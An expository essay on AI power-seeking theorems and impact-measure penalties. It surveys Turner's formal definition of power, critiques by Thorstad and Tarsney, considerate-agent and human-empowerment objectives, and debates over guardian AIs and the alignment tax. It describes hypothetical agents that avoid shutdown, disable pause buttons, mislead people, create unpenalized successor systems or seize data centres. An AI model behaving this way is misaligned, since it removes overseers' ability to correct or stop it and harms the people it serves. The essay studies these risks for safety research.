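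Turner could answer that the task reward minus the penalty is itself a goal, so the conjecture applies to it directly. Under his stronger wording, the new optimal policy could be catastrophic only because of power-seeking, and the penalty has removed the incentive for that, so the policy would not be catastrophic. But a goal that penalizes gaining power is unusual, so what most goals favour is weak evidence of what this one favours. The toxic drug is also a direct counterexample to the stronger wording, unless such cases are impossible in practice, and Turner's own estimate for an idealized penalty did not rule them out.

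### A formal definition of power

The mathematical work on power-seeking mostly concerns the convergence claim. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, kept the rules of a small world fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what the optimal policies have in common. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

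V* is the agent's attainable utility from state s onwards for a goal with reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor in front converts a total over time into an average per step, which keeps the result finite when the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to Off, where it stays shut down forever. The other leads to a room with two states, A and B, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In Off, the agent gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the room, it can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so the room has more POWER.

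These averages depend on how the goals are drawn. If the only goal under consideration were to be in Off, then Off would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by looking at every way of rearranging the same rewards. Take any three different numbers, such as 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the three states in all six possible ways:

| Off | A | B | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
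| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | The room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | The room |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | The room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | The room |

The room wins in four of the six cases, whichever three numbers one starts with. Mathematicians call such a set of rearrangements an *orbit*. In the paper, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it.

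The main theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose that one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, as the room contains a copy of Off. Then, under certain conditions on how the sets overlap with the remaining outcomes, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. So such agents tend not to stay forever in any one state when there are others they could stay in. Because a shut-down agent can't leave that state, they tend to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even though hardly any resemble the game's actual scoring.

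The effect can be much stronger than four to two. If the agent could stay in any of 999 states other than Off, and all the rewards differed, Off would be best in only one in a thousand rearrangements of the rewards. In his 2022 dissertation, Turner extended the results to *retargetable* decision procedures, which people can point at different outcomes by changing a setting. These procedures need not find the optimal policy. He also proved that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

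### Where the health assistant fits

The health assistant fits into the same three-state world. In Off, the patient is dead and people have switched the assistant off. In A, she is alive and under treatment, and in B, she is alive and untreated. The scores for Off, A and B are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively, which puts the assistant in the top row of the table. Its best plan is to give up POWER, because Off has the least POWER and the highest score.

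The theorem is therefore consistent with the reader's objection. It implies that goals like the health score make up at most half of any orbit, and often a small minority. But designers don't pick goals at random. They often ask for the absence of something, such as illness or complaints, and destruction can be a very effective way to achieve that.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that assuming an arbitrary one is only a starting point when nothing else is known. Their results cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They describe one world in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER take it away from others. They conjectured that agents that care about the distant future would accumulate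 resources at other agents' expense. The theorems therefore support the claim about convergence but do not prove the claim about cause.

If the theorems carry over to real agents, a power penalty would address a common tendency, but it would have to outweigh the benefits of staying switched on. Even then, the theorems would give no reason to think an agent under the penalty is harmless.

### Money and bank robbery

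In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems give little support even to the fear that AI systems will take over. He points out that an agent may not pursue something that would help it achieve its goals, and that if it does, it may not go to catastrophic lengths. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity, one has to show that agents would want power enough to accept that result, but the theorem about shutdown shows only that many goals favour keeping options open.

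An older theorem is more closely connected to harm. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. If it cares only up to some limit c, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere exceeds c. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares nothing for people would obviously treat them badly, and that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live.

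The power penalty still has a clear use under his reply. If designers get the weights wrong and the agent takes resources from people, those resources will usually make it better at many things, and a penalty on average ability will register the gain. The cause claim is most convincing for this type of catastrophe. The toxic drug is different because the agent harms people without taking anything from them.

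### Counting sheep

Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single Off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the room, so by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If agents would behave like this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that the different ways of counting sheep are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown is no longer convincing.

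Dreamland also creates a problem for a power penalty, though Thorstad does not discuss it. If Dreamland has 99 states and the auxiliary goals give each state a random value, as in the gridworlds, an agent there would have a POWER of 0.99, compared with 2/3 in the room. A penalty based on those goals would be larger for entering Dreamland than for entering the room. The designers can avoid this by choosing auxiliary goals that ignore trivial differences between states, but then they have to decide which differences are trivial.

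### Rearranged values and a cure for cancer

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that rearranging an agent's rewards is little help in predicting its behaviour, because the agent acts on the values it has. An agent that prefers shutdown doesn't become less willing to shut down just because many rearrangements would favour survival. He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that lead him to do harm, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous.

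The counting argument could still matter if training gave AI systems goals more or less at random. Thorstad doubts that training works this way, and discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that resembles the health assistant. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he described as far from the best available. It refused, replying that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are unlikely to take a badly worded goal so literally.

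This is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can recognize the right response, while tests of agents with real access to software show how they act. Turner similarly argued in his dissertation that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it, because it is optimizing something else. Thorstad also separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and his main complaint is that nobody has shown that advanced agents will lack either. That puts the burden of proof on those who predict disaster, but it doesn't show that the agents will be safe.

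If Thorstad is right about moral understanding, an agent that refuses to give people tumours should also refuse to give them a drug that it knows will destroy their livers. Good values would then prevent the harms that a power penalty misses, and the penalty would mainly get in the way of useful work. If he is right only that the theorems prove less than people have claimed, the penalty is still a reasonable precaution. It would work in Russell's example, because a system would need enormous power to give everyone a tumour. It would miss the toxic drug, which reaches just as many people through ordinary pharmacies without the agent gaining power.

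### When there is no fact about which option has more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the convergence claim. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. He considers agents that maximize expected utility and have random goals, meaning that every outcome has the same prior chance of being the favourite. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers every lottery it already had and some new ones. If the new situation widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. With some idealization, survival and free information widen the range, so they count as forms of power.

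Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and also predict what agents with random goals will prefer. His proof uses two options, shown here with ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

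| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is bad, the rest are good | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is good, the rest are bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which option gives more power depends on which kind of goal is more common. An AUP penalty measures the power each option gives by averaging over the auxiliary goals that the designers picked. Suppose each auxiliary goal rewards a single outcome, and all ten outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing, so that each auxiliary goal starts at 0.10. Gaining the ability to rule out an outcome then raises the average by only 0.01, while gaining the ability to make one likelier raises it by 0.15. The health assistant would want the ability to rule out an outcome, which has the smaller penalty, because under its goal illness is the only bad outcome and everything else, including death, is good.

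Tarsney thinks that power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to prefer that position to most alternatives, unless reaching it requires great sacrifice or the agent's prospects are already excellent. A power penalty should therefore be most reliable against an outright takeover, which it would detect under nearly any choice of auxiliary goals. For smaller gains, the penalty may depend heavily on which goals the designers chose.

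He also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing any. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. A patient who follows all her assistant's advice gives it power in much the same way, even if she could stop listening tomorrow. A penalty on gains in power would apply when the assistant earns her trust, but not when it later uses that trust to give her a fatal prescription.

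## A better solar cell

An AI that sets out to invent a better solar cell has a lot to learn first, and if it succeeds, its owner may become very rich. Readers raised both points when Turner presented the power penalty in 2020. One reader, Steve, imagined his AI starting with a materials science textbook. Reading it would teach the AI a subject it didn't know, and knowledge is proverbially power, so he asked whether the penalty disallows the reading.

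Turner replied that this depends on how much power the agent gains from the reading compared with other plans, and that the agent prefers plans that don't gain unnecessary power. In his own example, a well-behaved paperclip maker reads a beginner's guide to paperclips and then makes a few extra. The answer is sensible, but it depends almost entirely on what counts as "unnecessary" power.

### When power is unnecessary

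Another reader worried that an agent with limited power would be like someone fighting a fire with a squirt gun. Turner answered that the penalty is a trade-off and not a cap. These invented figures show what that means for the textbook:

| Plan | Reward | Power gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker with existing cells | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Read the textbook, then design a cell | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Read the whole library, then design a cell | 0.75 | 0.40 |

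Reading the textbook adds 0.40 to the reward and 0.04 to the agent's power, so it is worthwhile at any λ below 10. Reading the rest of the library adds 0.05 to the reward and 0.35 to the agent's power, so it is worthwhile only when λ is below about 0.14. When λ is between about 0.14 and 10, the agent reads the textbook but not the rest of the library.

Power is therefore "unnecessary" when its benefit to the task is smaller than the penalty for gaining it. Whether the same knowledge is necessary can depend on the alternatives. At λ = 1, the agent in the table does not read the library, but if no good textbook existed, it would read the whole library at any λ below about 1.15.

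The power gain from reading may also be smaller than it looks. Attainable utility already allows for anything the agent could do from now on, including reading the book, so having already read it only saves time. Suppose the reading takes ten hours and each hour of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996, the discount factor from the gridworlds. Reading the book then raises attainable utility by about 4 percent of its final value for a goal that depends on materials science, and not at all for other goals. If the agent instead has to make a discovery that takes 1,000 hours of research, the rise is about 98 percent.

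Under this measure, the agent receives little penalty for reading material it could already access, and most of the penalty falls on the research itself. That supports Turner's relaxed view of the textbook. It also means that reading a dangerous manual adds as little penalty as reading a harmless one, provided the agent could have opened it at any time.

Turner said that the penalty covers only the power an agent *expects* to gain. Suppose that while testing compounds for solar cells, the agent stumbles on one with far more valuable uses. It isn't penalized before the discovery, because it didn't expect it, or afterwards, because it would still have the knowledge if it did nothing. A reader who raised a similar case, in which an agent happens to learn how to persuade people of anything, wondered whether the danger lies in seeking power or in having it. Turner thought the danger was in seeking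 it. He argued that if an agent already has a lot of power and no catastrophe has followed, its continued existence changes little, and the harm comes when power changes hands. But a chance discovery can shift power to an agent that didn't seek it.

### The owner's gain

Another reader thought the main problem would come after the invention. A great new solar cell makes its owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense, and the reader understood the penalty to forbid that, along with competence at anything zero-sum. This seemed partly good to the reader, but it might lead people to use agents without the penalty. The reader added that penalized agents might do rather well at open-source work.

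Turner answered that the idealized penalty does not directly penalize power that the *user* gains. He did not settle the question of indirect effects, because the answer depends on which idealizations one makes.

The owner's new fortune can indirectly increase the agent's power. If the owner would spend a tenth of it on whatever the agent recommends, the agent can expect to achieve more of almost any goal, and the penalty rises with the fortune. If the owner ignores the agent's advice, the fortune adds nothing to the agent's abilities. The penalty therefore increases as the owner trusts the agent more and controls both the agent and the money less tightly.

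Penalizing an agent's gain in power, rather than its changes to the world, is the right approach for preventing an AI takeover, but it does little to prevent other harms. A company with complete control of its agent could use the new cell to bankrupt its rivals, buy up the electricity grid and set prices for a continent, while the agent's own power hardly changed.

The case also undermines Turner's reason for measuring the agent's abilities instead of people's, which was that an agent that seizes resources gains what people lose. With the solar cell, the owner gains and other people lose, and the measure of the agent's abilities reflects neither change. If the owner's control became nearly total, most people would lose the ability to get what they want, which is a catastrophe by Turner's definition. This wouldn't disprove the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which concerns unaligned goals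 and so doesn't cover a few people using an obedient agent against everyone else.

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed the penalty based on a long list of variables about the world, objected that a penalty on one agent's abilities may not count the power of another system that the agent creates. He thought the attainable-utility penalty probably allows an agent to create such a system and gives it a reason to do so. Turner replied that, in concept, an agent that gets another system to pursue its goal has become better able to get that goal achieved, so a penalty on power in the ordinary sense would apply. But he conceded that none of his changes to the formula had fixed the problem. He expected it to be a fault in how the formula measures inaction, which a better design could correct, while Armstrong considered it a fundamental weakness. Turner had no design that removed the incentive,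 and whether one exists is still disputed.

### Agents that count other people's prospects

A more direct approach is to put other people's prospects into the agent's reward. Turner had avoided this because of what the agent would need to know about people. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, accept some of that burden. Their agent collects its ordinary reward until it finishes its task, and then receives

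α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Here r is the ordinary reward for the last step, γ is the discount factor, and s is the state in which the agent leaves the world. Each V is a guess at how much reward somebody else can expect from that state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to everyone else's expected reward, respectively.

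In one of their experiments, two agents share a workshop with a single key, and each needs the key to make a box. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, which prevents nearly all the harm. The first agent returns it as soon as α₂ exceeds 1/90, so even a very small weight on the second agent's score is enough. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers the first's score by another 8 points and raises the second's by 8, so the total doesn't improve.

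The workshop example had only one other party. When there are several, the result depends on how the designers combine the parties' prospects. Alamdari's group suggests that the agent could maximize the average, the lowest figure, or an average that counts losses from the starting state but not gains. This table uses invented figures to compare two options for the inventor, which can either leave its owner with an exclusive patent or publish the design for anyone to use.

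| Plan | Owner | Rival | Household | Average | Lowest | Average, no credit for gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Exclusive patent | 150 | 20 | 22 | 64 | 20 | 30 |
| Publish the design | 60 | 60 | 40 | 53 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that maximizes the average prefers the patent, because the owner's gain is much larger than the rival's loss. So an agent can be considerate in this sense and still concentrate power. An agent that goes by the lowest figure prefers publishing. The version that gives no credit for gains penalizes the patent by 10 points and doesn't penalize publishing. That is closest to what the reader who worried about the owner seemed to want.

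All three columns assume that the designers can measure a company's prospects and a household's on the same scale. Alamdari and colleagues list this among their limitations, and they do not say how an agent would acquire realistic value functions. Their main method also assumes that the agent finishes before anyone else acts and that the others then follow fixed habits, but a rival manufacturer would respond to a new solar cell, perhaps by inventing a better one. An agent that expects a poor final score may also put off finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if it receives a penalty at every step and doesn't discount the future, but this guarantee would not cover a research agent that is rewarded for each day of work.

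The weights can also cause harm. In one example, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden. An agent that assigns her ten times the normal weight gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take a longer route. A solar agent that gave the same weight to the owners of coal plants might hold back the new cell and leave everyone with more expensive electricity.

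*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the method for AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. It suggests giving larger weights to people with lower expected returns, which would help the household in the table. It also describes a measure that counts *options*, which are skills that a person can start using from certain states of the world. The agent gets more reward if it leaves other people able to start using more of these skills.

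By that count, the exclusive patent looks almost harmless, because the rival keeps every option it had. It can still make its old cells, even if nobody buys them any more. Another version weights each option by its value, which would include the rival's lost sales but requires value functions again.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The owner and the rival are in much the same position as the user and the bystander in an experiment from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). An assistant serves the user in a small grid, which the bystander also has to move around in. Boxes block the way, and the assistant can move them. Nobody tells the assistant to hinder the bystander, and its reward depends only on the user.

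The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps, using the actions the bystander would normally take rather than the most informative ones possible. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They tested 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels, and trained assistants with two objectives.

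The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment ranged from 27 to 96 percent. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts when it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27 percent when it tried to raise the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The assistant could freeze people from the start, so it was using power it already had, and a penalty on gaining power would not have applied.

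However, comparing the trained assistant with a random one can count mere neglect as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is, whereas an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident. Applied to the solar cell, such a measure would depend on what the reference agent does. If it invents the cell and publishes the design, every company that keeps a patent disempowers its rivals, but if it invents nothing, a company does so only when its rivals end up worse off than they would have been without the invention.

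Yang's group also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. In the solar case, that loss would fall on the owner who paid for the research.

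### Making human power the goal

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further and makes human power the agent's only goal. The agent gets no separate reward for inventing a solar cell, but it would invent one if cheaper electricity let people do more. It would also do so if someone asked for one and it had committed to following instructions, since that commitment gives people power too.

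Their metric starts from a wide range of things that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal g, the agent estimates V(g), the probability that the person would succeed, given what they know, how well they reason and how other people are likely to behave. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)²

If someone can choose between two certain outcomes, X = 1 + 1 = 2, which is one bit of power. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is no power. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable choices count for more. The agent doesn't have to guess the person's actual goal.

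To combine people, the agent adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total low, now and in the future. This makes it averse to inequality, because a person with few options contributes far more to the total than a person with many. Here are the patent and the published design again, with new invented figures:

| Plan | Owner | Rival | Household | Sum of 1/X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.500 |
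| Exclusive patent | 10 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.501 |
| Publish the design | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.375 |

The patent gives the owner seven more bits, which multiplies X by 128, but it is still slightly worse than doing nothing because the rival loses one bit. This proposal addresses the concern about a few powerful owners more directly than the others do.

The protection has limits. Taking away a person's last bit adds 0.5 to the sum, and Heitzig and Potham show that no gain by one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for it. But if three people go from one bit to two, the sum falls by 0.75, so a solar cell that helps millions could justify ruining a few. The metric also never counts the owner's power as bad in itself. If the rival kept all three bits, the patent would count as an improvement however powerful the owner became, unless the agent predicted that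 the owner would later use that power against other people.

Under some conditions the agent would concentrate power in one person. When it can divide a resource between two people, it splits it equally as long as each further unit adds no more power than the last. But if the whole resource is worth one bit of power and half of it only a quarter of a bit, an equal split gives a sum of about 1.68, while giving everything to one person gives 1.5, so the agent chooses the second option, which has the lower sum. Solar factories might well be like this, if half a production line is worth much less than half of a whole one.

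The paper's experiment tests none of this, because it involves only one human. A robot and a person share a small gridworld, and a locked door separates the person from the square they want to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that an agent can learn a useful sequence of actions from a measure of human power alone, at least in a world small enough to tabulate.

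Heitzig and his co-author acknowledge drawbacks. The agent might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would make them cooperate better. It would usually keep a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it considered itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button too. In one of their calculations, a person has an X of 100 with the robot's help, and the robot disables both buttons only if the person's X would fall to about 1 without it. An agent that ran a whole country's solar grid could make nearly that much difference. Turner, by contrast, wanted his penalty to make agents easier to switch off.

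Another drawback is that an agent doing materials research could accumulate findings that only it understands. In the paper's example of this problem, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls one feature of the world. Fewer than half of the switches have labels that a person can read. The robot hands over the readable switches and moves on to the next box, because passing on the others would take time and help nobody. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does, without having sought that control.

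A power penalty would count this gain, since a growing collection of switches helps with many auxiliary goals. An agent with both measures in its reward would have a reason to hand over or throw away the unreadable switches too. Handing things over works less well for knowledge, because the agent still has it after passing it on.

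## Protecting the future from other AI systems

Every agent in the earlier cases could, in principle, do its job without becoming very powerful. Turner described a probable exception, an agent that works alone to keep the future stable and in line with people's values. It would have to stop unaligned superintelligences before they grew too strong, and he thought a power penalty would probably rule out any plan that achieved this.

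### Why a guardian pays as much as a usurper

The penalty depends on how much an agent's power grows, regardless of how the agent would use it. Suppose a guardian needs control of every large data centre on Earth to prevent a disaster. Taking control is a power gain of 0.9, and preventing the disaster earns a reward of 0.9, so the guardian acts when the penalty's weight, λ, is below 1. A paperclip maker that wants the same data centres for its own purposes also gains 0.9 in power but earns 1.0, so it acts when λ is below 1.11. Designers who knew for certain which one they had built would hardly need the penalty. If they aren't certain, any λ low enough to let a guardian work would also let a paperclip maker take over.

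An agent is penalized even if it only defends the status quo. Suppose its average attainable utility is 50 today and would fall to 2 if a rival AI took over. If the agent prevents the takeover, the average stays at 50. But the penalty compares acting with doing nothing, so an agent that looks far enough ahead is penalized for a gain of 48. The same comparison led the gridworld agent to accept shutdown. Turner pointed out in 2018 that his proof about off-switches covers anything in the environment that might disable the agent. He considered this an advantage because it weakens the agent's drive to protect itself, but the proof also covers a hostile AI that might disable an agent meant to guard against it.

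He concluded that the idea of a "low-impact singleton" makes little sense, since a singleton is one agent in control of the whole world. He still expected penalized agents with imperfect goals to do useful work. The task reward carries some information about what people want, so a paperclip maker will at least make some paperclips. The chance of being switched off also gives an agent a reason to keep people's approval.

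In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Turner described an earlier idea for giving that approval more weight. "Doing nothing" would mean asking engineers to inspect the plan and then waiting a month or two. Suppose an agent has 50 points of power and a plan that would raise it to 90. If the engineers would leave the agent running, going ahead counts as a gain of 40. If they would switch it off, doing nothing leaves it with 0 points, so going ahead counts as a gain of 90. The penalty is therefore more than twice as large for a plan that alarms the engineers, but an agent guarding against other AI systems is still penalized for a gain of 40 even with their full support. Turner had not pursued the idea for some time, mostly because he had become more pessimistic about using AUP on very capable agents.

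Designers could instead give the guardian its data centres before it starts, since the penalty ignores power that an agent already has. They would then depend entirely on having given it the right goal.

### By-product, means or task

How much a power penalty interferes with an ambitious task depends on the role of power in that task. An agent that cures a disease may gain power as a by-product. A large manufacturer gains power as a means, because more factories make more goods. For an agent enforcing a ban on superintelligence, having power over anyone who might break the ban is the task itself. This table reuses the invented figures for the cure, except those for seizing the laboratories, and adds the other two tasks. The last column shows when each plan is the agent's best choice.

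| Task | Plan | Reward | Power gain | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | Run the laboratories itself | 1.0 | 0.5 | below 0.22 |
| | Propose experiments for people to carry out | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 to 18 |
| Supply 10 million heat pumps | Build and run new factories | 1.0 | 0.4 | below 0.67 |
| | Design factories for other firms to run | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 to 7.4 |
| | Use only the factory it has | 0.13 | 0.01 | 7.4 to 13 |
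| Enforce a ban | Control all large data centres | 0.9 | 0.9 | below 1 |
| | Control half of them | 0.45 | 0.45 | never |

The manufacturer loses more than the medical agent does. At λ = 1, it passes its designs to other firms, which deliver 8 million heat pumps instead of 10 million. At λ = 10, it uses only its own factory and delivers 1.3 million. A moderate penalty therefore moves the power to other firms with a tolerable loss of output, while a heavy one mostly reduces output.

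With the ban, the agent scores well exactly to the extent that it can overrule other people. If it controls a share p of the data centres, its score is

0.9p − λ × 0.9p = 0.9p × (1 − λ)

The best p is 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes the agent take a little power and do a moderate amount of good. The agent would receive the full penalty even if nobody ever tried to break the ban, because the penalty is for being *able* to stop them.

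Some real data centres would be harder to control than others. Suppose nine tenths of them belong to companies that would let the agent in, and controlling all of these would increase its power by 0.4. The rest belong to armies that the agent would have to overpower, which would increase its power by a further 0.5. Controlling the military sites adds only 0.09 to the reward, so the agent leaves them alone when λ is above 0.18. Although a manufacturer that fails to supply a tenth of its customers has still done most of its job, a ban may fail completely if it exempts armies.

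### Would limiting power address the danger?

Several researchers doubted that a working penalty would help much. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner spent five minutes listing possible reasons for such doubts, then asked other researchers for theirs.

Wei Dai, one of those who answered, noted that AUP aims to avoid catastrophes and may allow smaller harms. An AI that was safe only because of AUP would be unsafe for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget or helping someone get ahead in life. People would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk, where smaller harms might be worth accepting. But the penalty obstructs the most direct work of that kind, which is stopping dangerous AI systems. If Dai and Turner are both right, few suitable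 jobs remain, though research on how to align AI may be one.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought people will need AI systems that help them design and enforce agreements, negotiate, build better-aligned AI, predict the effects of AI and improve institutions. He feared a future in which AI makes the world change faster and faster. People would understand less and less of what is going on, have to rely on AI to achieve anything, and so lose the ability to choose their own future. He thought this more likely than a disaster in which someone wants an AI to have a small impact and it has a large one. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the help people want.

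His question is a very strong objection to a state-change penalty, because the help he describes would transform the world. It is a somewhat weaker objection to a power penalty, because his list mixes all three kinds of task. An agent can predict the effects of AI, or draft a treaty, and gain power only as a by-product. A negotiator needs some power as a means, because it must have something to offer or withhold, while enforcement is the only task on the list that consists in having power.

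Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each agent could push the world in any direction, which might slow events down. It would also keep any single agent's abilities from growing unexpectedly, and the combined effect of many agents would not exceed the sum of their allowances. But ten thousand agents that each gained a ten-thousandth of the control people now have could together take all of it. In Christiano's story, people also hand over much of the power, and the penalty may not count power gained that way. Turner later conceded that it isn't clear how limiting any single agent would stop the world from gradually going wrong.

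Christiano described one situation in which people would need low-impact AI. They can build an AI that would quickly transform the world, they have all decided not to, and their main fear is doing so by accident. He thought this situation was coherent but quite unlikely. It also requires everyone to stick to that decision, and a penalized agent would be a poor choice for enforcing it.

### The alignment tax

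The *alignment tax* is the performance, time or money that developers give up to make an AI system safe. Turner thought impact measures impose a large one. He expected penalized agents to be competitive at jobs of limited scope, such as construction or answering questions, but not at many others. In the heat-pump example, a firm that lowers λ from 1 to 0.5 delivers 10 million pumps instead of 8 million, and its agent's power gain rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Its rivals then have a commercial reason to lower λ too.

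In the interview with Filan, Turner described the penalty strength as a knob that sets how much impact an AGI may have. Even if researchers got the knob right, he said, firms would feel pressure to turn it up a little further. He also mentioned the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when many parties can each take a risky step alone. The party that most underestimates the danger then decides for everyone. Suppose 20 developers choose their settings independently and each has a 5 percent chance of allowing too much impact. The chance that at least one does so is

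1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Turner expected that someone would turn the knob too far. In 2018, he had similarly written that even with a perfect measure, the arrangement did not look like a stable equilibrium.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected to giving people a slider with safety at one end and capability at the other, then trying to persuade them to keep it near the safe end. He would have preferred a method in which the two improve together. As a fallback, he favoured *mild optimization*, in which an agent tries less hard to maximize its score. An agent under an impact measure still searches as hard as it can for plans that score well, including plans that exploit a mistake in the measure.

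The penalty doesn't necessarily make an agent worse at its task. It can never improve the task score of an agent that already finds the optimal policy, but real learning agents seldom find it. Turner pointed to SafeLife, where the penalized agent sometimes earned more task reward than the unpenalized one. That is a fair reply about present training methods, but it is little evidence about competition for markets or territory, which SafeLife doesn't include.

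*De emphasise alignment emphasise restraint* proposes "restrained" AI, which does not pursue scope-sensitive goals (roughly, goals for which a larger result always counts for more), either as ends or as means. It accepts that critics will call such systems uncompetitive, and asks whether this is a bigger hindrance than the alignment tax that developers face anyway. It also warns that AI which faithfully does what its users intend could speed up the concentration of power, as in the case of the solar cell's owner. Judging by the three worked tasks, restraint might hinder a medical project very little, but it would prevent a lone guardian from doing its task at all.

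### What both sides might accept

Turner agreed with much of the pessimism and wrote that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the work mainly as *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, comparisons with animals can't settle whether optimal agents seek power, because animals aren't optimal. This applies both to the argument that AI won't seek power because chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet, and to the reply that intelligent machines will gain resources and thrive because intelligent animals do. With a formal definition of power, people can instead ask which reward functions have optimal policies that gain it.

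This defence has some support. Thorstad and Tarsney could dispute the theorems in detail because Turner and his colleagues had stated them precisely. But Turner later decided that his own posts were confused about what a reward function does. Matthew Barnett, in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, also points out that almost any research could claim to reduce confusion, so the claim alone doesn't show that impact research deserves priority. He still thinks there is a case for prioritizing it, because it focuses on avoiding catastrophe and has made visible progress.

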